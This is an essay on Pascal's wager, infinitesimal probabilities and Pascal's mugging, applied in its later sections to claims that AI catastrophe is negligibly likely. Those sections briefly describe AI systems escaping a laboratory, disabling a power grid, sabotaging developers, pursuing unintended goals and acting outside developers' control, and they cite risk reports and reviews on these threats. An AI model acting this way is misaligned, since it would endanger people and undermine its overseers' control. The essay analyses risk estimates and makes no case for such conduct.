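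Oppy's conclusion also requires almost exact indifference between gods. If atheists and agnostics find the Christian God more likely than some rival, such as the god of 43-year-olds, by even one in a trillion, then p is at least one in a trillion, which is enough for Pascal's argument. For p to be infinitesimal, infinitely many other gods must be as likely as Pascal's or only infinitesimally less likely.

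### Can anyone have an infinitesimal credence?

Hájek's point that we should either accept both infinite utilities and infinitesimal probabilities or reject both helps the sceptic somewhat. It makes infinitesimal credences available, but it doesn't show that the evidence supports one. Jordan would reject both kinds of number. He thinks Pascal's defenders should treat salvation as a very large finite good, because the wager is meant for ordinary people and its defenders should distrust any version they couldn't expect such people to use.

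Jordan also finds it unclear how anyone could measure a credence smaller than every positive real number. Hájek and Jackson report that Wenmackers discusses whether it is psychologically possible for humans to have one. Bets for ordinary sums can't distinguish such a credence from zero. If p = 1/ω, the $100 million bet on God's existence is worth 100,000,000/ω dollars, which is less than a penny, so the sceptic should turn it down, as someone with zero credence would. Only a choice involving infinite value, such as whether to sell a possibly fake ticket to salvation, could show the difference.

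Another difficulty is which infinitesimal to choose. If salvation is worth ω, a credence of 1/ω makes the expected value of the wager finite, but a credence of 1/√ω leaves it infinite, so a sceptic has to say more than that the credence is "infinitesimal". Adam Elga showed in 2004 that under the usual requirements, that such probabilities be regular and infinitesimally close to the standard ones, a given outcome can receive almost any infinitesimal value. Hájek and Easwaran have objected that we cannot even specify a particular system of hyperreal numbers. Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, disputes that objection but still regards the infinitesimal values as underdetermined. Wenmackers replies that real-valued probabilities are also partly arbitrary when there are infinitely many possibilities. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it helps less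 with the wager, where the arbitrary part of the credence determines what the person should do.

Easwaran also argues that hyperreal numbers have far more structure than credences in ordinary propositions, so some differences between hyperreals correspond to no difference between those credences. It is hard to see what in a person's mind could make their credence in God 1/ω rather than 2/ω.

Timothy Williamson published a more technical objection in 2007. In his example, a fair coin is tossed once a second forever, and x is the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss has a 1/2 chance of heads, so x is half the probability that all the later tosses land heads. The later tosses are also an endless sequence of fair tosses, starting one second later, so Williamson holds that their probability of all landing heads is also x. Then x = x/2, which is true only if x = 0. This holds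 even if infinitesimals are allowed, because half of a positive infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal.

Ruth Weintraub replied that Williamson assumes it doesn't matter which toss we label as the first, an assumption that theories of infinitesimal probability reject. On those theories, "all heads from the second toss" is more probable than "all heads from the first toss" because it also covers the case in which the first toss lands tails. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, goes further, calling the argument "refuted prior to publication", though Matthew Parker has defended it. If Williamson is right, an endless run of heads is possible but has probability zero, even when infinitesimals are allowed. Regularity would then be false, so a sceptic could no longer use it as a reason to prefer an infinitesimal credence in God to zero, though an infinitesimal credence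 would not be ruled out.

### Learning from evidence

An infinitesimal credence seems more open-minded than zero, but it responds to ordinary evidence almost as badly. The probability of "G and E" cannot be greater than the probability of G, so

P(G | E) ≤ P(G) / P(E)

Suppose a person thinks an apparent miracle has a probability of 1/1,000 but would be certain to happen if God existed. If their credence in God starts at one in a million, the miracle raises it to one in a thousand, and a second, independent miracle of the same strength raises it to about a half. If their credence starts at the infinitesimal 1/ω, the first miracle raises it to 1,000/ω and the second to about 1,000,000/ω, which is still infinitesimal. No finite number of such miracles would raise it to a non-infinitesimal value.

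Evidence could raise an infinitesimal credence in God to a non-infinitesimal one only if the evidence itself had an infinitesimal probability. Duncan's parting sea does not qualify, because there was already a small but non-infinitesimal chance that he would have exactly that experience through a hoax or a hallucination. Correctly predicting an endless sequence of coin tosses might qualify, but nobody could live long enough to check the prediction. So Lindley and Duncan's criticism of zero credence also applies to a sceptic whose credence is 1/ω.

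A sceptic might try to escape the problem of learning about God by rejecting conditionalization. Pruss has argued that infinitesimal probabilities let people reason to foregone conclusions. Suppose two numbers are drawn from a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Whichever number you see first, only finitely many are smaller, so you will be almost certain that the other is larger. Colin Howson's *Repelling a Prussian charge with a solution to a paradox of Dubins* responds that Pruss's argument relies on conditionalization, and challenges the use of conditionalization in such cases. But those cases involve infinitely many possible observations. The problem of learning about God arises with only two, that the miracle happens or that it doesn't, and Howson's reply gives a sceptic no reason to update differently there.

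### Averaging over doubts

A sceptic who finds the case for an infinitesimal credence persuasive will probably not be certain of it. Suppose that they are 99 percent confident in Oppy's argument, and give the remaining 1 percent to the view that simplicity makes Pascal's God worth a credence of one in a million. If their credence in God is the average of what the two views recommend, weighted by their confidence in each, it is

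p = (0.99 × an infinitesimal) + (0.01 × 0.000001)

This is slightly more than one in a hundred million. In general, if a person gives an ordinary weight w to a view on which the credence should be an ordinary number r, the average is at least w × r, which is also ordinary. The same applies to an atheist who is 99 percent sure that the idea of God is contradictory. To keep p infinitesimal, a person would have to give zero or infinitesimal weight to every view on which it is ordinary. That would take a lot of confidence in an argument whose step from ignorance to equal shares is disputed.

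Duncan uses a similar average for people whose credence is a range. If someone's credence runs from 0 to 1/100 and they treat every value in between as equally likely to be right, he calculates that they should evaluate a bet as if its probability were the midpoint, 1/200.

The sceptic can object that uncertainty about what to believe is different from uncertainty about God. If Oppy's argument is correct, the evidence supports an infinitesimal credence, and a person's doubts about the argument are not evidence that God exists. This objection has some force, since theories of ideal rationality often assume that people never make logical mistakes. But actual people do make them, and a sceptic who relies on this objection has to act on an infinitesimal credence while admitting a 1 percent chance that it is infinitely too low.

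Averaging over uncertainty about Pascal's premises also causes trouble for Pascal. Hájek considers someone who gives an ordinary positive probability to all of the premises being true, with salvation worth ∞. According to the mixed-strategy objection, every action has infinite expected utility if those premises are true. Multiplying that utility by the person's credence in the premises still gives infinity, so they can't rank any action above another, even if they think Pascal was almost certainly wrong. Hájek calls this "Pascal's Revenge". If the person also gives an ordinary probability to some source of infinitely negative utility, the expected utility becomes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

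## Dismissing AI catastrophe as negligibly likely

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity often hear that the chance is too small to matter. Hájek and Jackson list AI, nuclear policy, global warming and DNA research among the practical questions to which philosophers have applied Pascal's reasoning.

Derek Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) draws the parallel most directly. Leben first sets out an argument against creating AI. Its premises are that any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, that the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, and that there is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity. The word "plausible" is meant to exclude cases like a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that one chemist feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.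 Leben doesn't say how probable an event must be to count as plausible.

Leben ends up in favour of AI, although Hájek and Jackson cite him as an opponent. He points out that humanity might also die out because it has no superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, to protect it from some other threat. If both catastrophes are plausible, he argues, the two infinite losses cancel, and the decision depends on finite benefits such as an end to poverty and disease.

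This cancellation doesn't work. If extinction is worth −∞, both options have an expected utility of −∞, and adding finite benefits to one of them doesn't break the tie. If extinction is worth −ω, and its chance is 5 percent with AI and 3 percent without, then creating AI is worse by 0.02ω, which no finite benefit can offset. The choice then depends on the evidence about which option makes extinction less likely.

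Most arguments about AI don't depend on an infinite loss. The deaths of all of the roughly 8 billion people alive today would be an enormous but finite loss.

### Four meanings of "negligible"

Someone who calls the probability of AI catastrophe negligible could mean any of these:

- The probability is zero.
- The probability is infinitesimal.
- The probability is an ordinary positive one, but small enough to treat as zero when making decisions. This is *rounding down*.
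- Nobody can defend any particular number, so decision-makers should leave the probability out.

Assigning an infinitesimal probability is a better escape when the stake is finite than it was from Pascal's wager. The sceptic about God had to choose an infinitesimal small enough relative to the value of salvation. If an AI catastrophe would cost 8 billion lives, any infinitesimal is small enough, because 8 billion times 1/ω is infinitesimal, and so is 8 billion times the much larger 1/√ω.

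Unlike a zero or infinitesimal credence, a small ordinary probability can still produce a large expected loss. If the chance of AI killing everyone is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives. A government would spend a lot to prevent 8,000 deaths. Anyone who accepts a figure like this and still wants to ignore the danger needs a reason to round the probability down to zero.

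### Pascal's mugging

The best-known reason comes from a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents Pascal values as much as one happy day. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal many extra happy days of life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) chance that the mugger can and will keep such a promise.

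If the mugger promised 10 quadrillion days, the expected gain would exactly equal the price. He offers 1,000 quadrillion, which makes the expected utility of paying

(1/10¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. Every number in the story is finite, so objections to infinite utility don't apply.

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal resists more successfully. He puts the chance that the mugger would come back with 100 livres at one in 1,000, and the chance that he would come back with 20,000 much lower. If Pascal's credence always fell at least as fast as the promised reward rose, no promise would be worth the wallet. The mugger gets around this by claiming he can grant any finite reward and asking for a single credence that he will keep whatever promise he makes.

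Rounding very small probabilities down to zero would block the mugger's argument. In 2014 Nicholas J. J. Smith proposed a principle of "rationally negligible probabilities". For any lottery in a decision, there is some threshold above zero, and a rational person need not consider outcomes whose probability is below it. The threshold can vary between lotteries, so the principle doesn't give a fixed number. Bradley Monton went further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who maximize expected utility would needlessly make themselves poor in cases like the mugging, and that we should treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake.

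A probability threshold alone may not pick out the right possibilities to ignore. Hájek and Jackson borrow an example from Patrick Kaczmarek, in which a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of lives if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance of snow is astronomically small, but paying her seems more reasonable than paying Pascal's mugger. Some philosophers therefore suggest ignoring only outlandish possibilities, but they then have to explain what makes a possibility outlandish.

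### The costs of rounding down

Yoaav Isaacs replied to Smith in 2016 that ignoring small probabilities can justify taking great risks for small rewards. Suppose a person ignores probabilities below one in a million, and pressing a button pays a penny but carries a one in two million chance of death. The person would press the button every time it was offered. Two million presses would earn $20,000 but carry about a 63 percent chance of death. Smith could tell the person to assess the whole series at once, but then whether the danger counts depends on how they group their choices.

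In 2023, Pietro Cibinel raised the related problem that a lottery can consist entirely of improbable outcomes. If a billion tickets each carry a different prize, every outcome has a probability of one in a billion, and a person with the same threshold would ignore them all. To avoid this, the person needs a rule for which improbable outcomes to ignore and which to group together.

Petra Kosonen argues that rounding down also exposes people to *money pumps*. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which looks good to the person making it, that together leave them certain to lose money. Here is a simple one for someone whose threshold is one in a million:

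1. The person holds a ticket that pays $1 billion if two draws both succeed. The first has a 1/1,000 chance and the second a 1/10,000 chance. The combined chance is one in 10 million, so the person treats the ticket as worthless.
2. A trader offers a voucher that pays $1,000 if the first draw succeeds, in exchange for the ticket and 50 cents. The voucher has an expected value of $1, so the person accepts.
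3. If the first draw fails, the voucher is worthless and the person has lost 50 cents.
4. If the first draw succeeds, the ticket now has a 1/10,000 chance of winning, which is above the threshold, and an expected value of $100,000. The trader offers it back for the voucher and another 50 cents. The person accepts, and now holds the original ticket but has lost a dollar.

Whatever happens, the person would have done better to keep the ticket. Someone who foresaw the last trade could refuse the first, so this money pump works only on a person who doesn't look ahead. But it shows the problem, which is that the same prize goes from worthless to very valuable when its probability crosses the threshold.

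The alternative is to accept *fanaticism*, the view that any positive probability, however small, of a large enough finite good is better than a smaller finite good for certain. Hayden Wilkinson accepts it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He agrees that it has strange consequences, but thinks rejecting it has worse ones.

A series of small trades shows why rejecting fanaticism is difficult. Suppose we can exchange a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 99 percent chance of saving ten times as many. Each further exchange cuts the chance by 1 percent of its current value and multiplies the lives by ten. After 917 exchanges the chance is below one in 10,000. If every exchange was an improvement, and improvements add up, the final gamble is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that we can avoid this result only by saying that at some point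 a 1 percent cut in the chance outweighs any increase in the number of lives, or that a series of improvements can leave us worse off. Hájek and Jackson think it is still an open question whether fanaticism is correct, so rounding down remains a disputed rule even for cases as far-fetched as the mugger's.

### Is the probability infinitesimal?

Oppy's argument for an infinitesimal credence in God relied on infinitely many possible gods, none more likely than Pascal's. AI catastrophe has no comparable set of rivals. It is a broad class of outcomes, more like a radium atom decaying sometime this afternoon than one decaying at exactly noon.

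Detailed scenarios can make AI catastrophe look like a narrower range of outcomes than it is. A story in which a particular AI system escapes from a particular laboratory on a particular day and disables a particular power grid might have a probability of one in 100 million. But a million such stories, no two of which could both happen, would have a combined probability of 1 percent. Rejecting each story as far-fetched therefore does not show that AI catastrophe in general is far-fetched.

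Critics can answer that the stories share the same steps. Someone must build an AI much more capable than people, it must act against human interests, everyone must fail to stop it, and the result must be extinction. If any of these steps is very unlikely, so is every story that includes it. This is a good argument for a low probability, but not for an infinitesimal one. If each of the four steps has a one in 100 chance given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is one in 100 million and the expected loss is 80 lives. Multiplying a finite number of ordinary probabilities gives an ordinary probability. At least one step would need an infinitesimal probability itself, and a critic who believed that would face the same difficulties as the sceptic about God in learning from evidence and averaging over doubts.

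A probability of zero would require one of the steps to be impossible, or a reason to give it no chance. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and the best-known critic of warnings about AI, once called a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI capabilities, "utterly impossible". A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* replied that this was too strong even for the most extreme versions, which seemed very unlikely but possible. The commenter read LeCun's overall position as more moderate: the danger today is very low, people can probably manage it in various ways, and they can reconsider if things start to look bleak.

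### What the critics mean

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0 percent. The software engineer Grady Booch put it at about zero, and compared it to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move into a corner and suffocate him. That chance is an ordinary positive number. If a room holds 10²⁶ oxygen molecules and each has a one in ten chance of being in the corner, the chance that they are all there is one in 10 to the power of 10²⁶. Even multiplied by 8 billion lives, it is far too small to justify spending a penny. If the chance of AI catastrophe were like this, nobody would need a special rule for rounding it down to zero. But the oxygen calculation relies on well-tested physics, and there is no similar theory of AI.

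In 2024, LeCun put the probability of AI catastrophe below 0.01 percent and said that an asteroid was more likely to wipe us out. In September 2026 he told Axios, for *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that any guess was a wild one, but that AI doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he is not worried "at all" about extinction, which is different from giving it a probability of zero. The "zero concerns" in the headline are actually about recent incidents in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control, which he blames on badly designed test environments.

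LeCun's threshold of 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000, is also the threshold that the naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 for treating a probability as zero. Buffon chose it because a healthy man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within a day, a risk such men ignore. The comparison works less well for a whole population. If 8 billion people each faced a separate one in 10,000 risk of death, about 800,000 of them would die. A one in 10,000 chance of everyone dying together has the same expected loss, but most people would consider it worse, since nobody would be left.

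LeCun's reasons are more persuasive than his probability estimate. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear and take control (Park Ji-eun, iNews24, 2026). He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. But jets are safe because engineers and regulators took crashes seriously, and his claim about AI also depends on people taking precautions, so it can't show that precautions are unnecessary.

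The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues against a narrower claim, that AI could cause extinction by 2030. He thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent at some point, but says that even a hostile superintelligence would need a way to kill every human, and that nobody has convincingly explained how it would do so. This is a reason to think complete extinction less likely than other disasters, but a weaker reason to rule out a catastrophe that leaves survivors. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan does not state a probability. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and objects mainly to how much the idea dominates public debate.

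### When there is no defensible number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. They don't claim that it is small. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with records of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress. That leaves estimates based on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

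A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with 95 percent confidence which is better. A forecaster who overstates rare dangers can therefore go undetected. The same rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero to something that then happens, so forecasters have a reason to err on the high side.

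These are strong objections to treating any single figure as a measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". If the high estimates are unreliable, though, so is the estimate that the danger is negligible. Hájek and Jackson argue similarly that if the probability of God's existence is undefined, so is the expected utility, and the calculation doesn't favor either choice. Policymakers then have to decide by some other means. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone could establish a 10 percent chance over a few decades, the issue would be a top priority.

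### Estimates and present systems

The published estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions.

| Who | Year | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Expert forecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%; a quarter above 1% |
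| AI researchers in a large survey | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years | Median 5%; mean 14.4% |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 2026 | Catastrophe, if someone builds superintelligence | 50% |

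The tournament's participants spent months trying to persuade one another and mostly failed. Critics of the 2023 survey point out that researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The individual figures come from people who speak publicly about the danger, so they are not a representative sample. Still, all of these estimates are far higher than Pascal's credence in the mugger. The lowest in the table, the expert forecasters' median of 0.38 percent, is 38 trillion times that credence and would mean an expected loss of about 30 million lives. To dismiss it, a rule that rounds small probabilities down to zero would have to ignore a chance of one in 263.

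Researchers can at least test current systems, though they usually report the results in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models as of summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a later assessment, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning ones with goals their developers didn't intend, was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"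 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

A low risk that depends on limited capabilities may not stay low as the models improve, so it is much easier to defend the claim that the risk is negligible today than the claim that it will remain negligible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine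 human control.

### Is precaution Pascalian at all?

Many people who want more caution deny that they are relying on small probabilities. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, human extinction is "the expected outcome". *The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes only that there is at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years. A reader objected that the starting probability for any given decade should be far below 1 percent, and that there was little evidence to raise it. METR's finding about the early warning threshold is some evidence for raising it, though it is about AI that helps with research and not about superintelligence itself. The two sides disagree about how likely the danger is, and neither needs Pascal's reasoning to settle that.

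The Pascalian worry has more force when it is about what one person can do. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, relying on plausible claims about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect it. Some arguments for donating to AI safety have the same structure. Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, that saves an expected 0.008 lives, and most donors could do better elsewhere. If we also count 100 trillion people who might live in the future, it saves an expected 100 lives, so the donation looks excellent, but only because the number of possible future people is large enough to offset the tiny probability.

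The EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* answers that the case for working on such causes is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, but few people think voters are victims of Pascal's mugging. The comparison holds in that small contributions add up. If a million people each lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, the total reduction is one in a million, which is worth 8,000 expected lives even if we count only people alive today. But we know roughly how votes add up to a result, while a donor to AI safety has much weaker evidence that the contribution lowers the risk at all.
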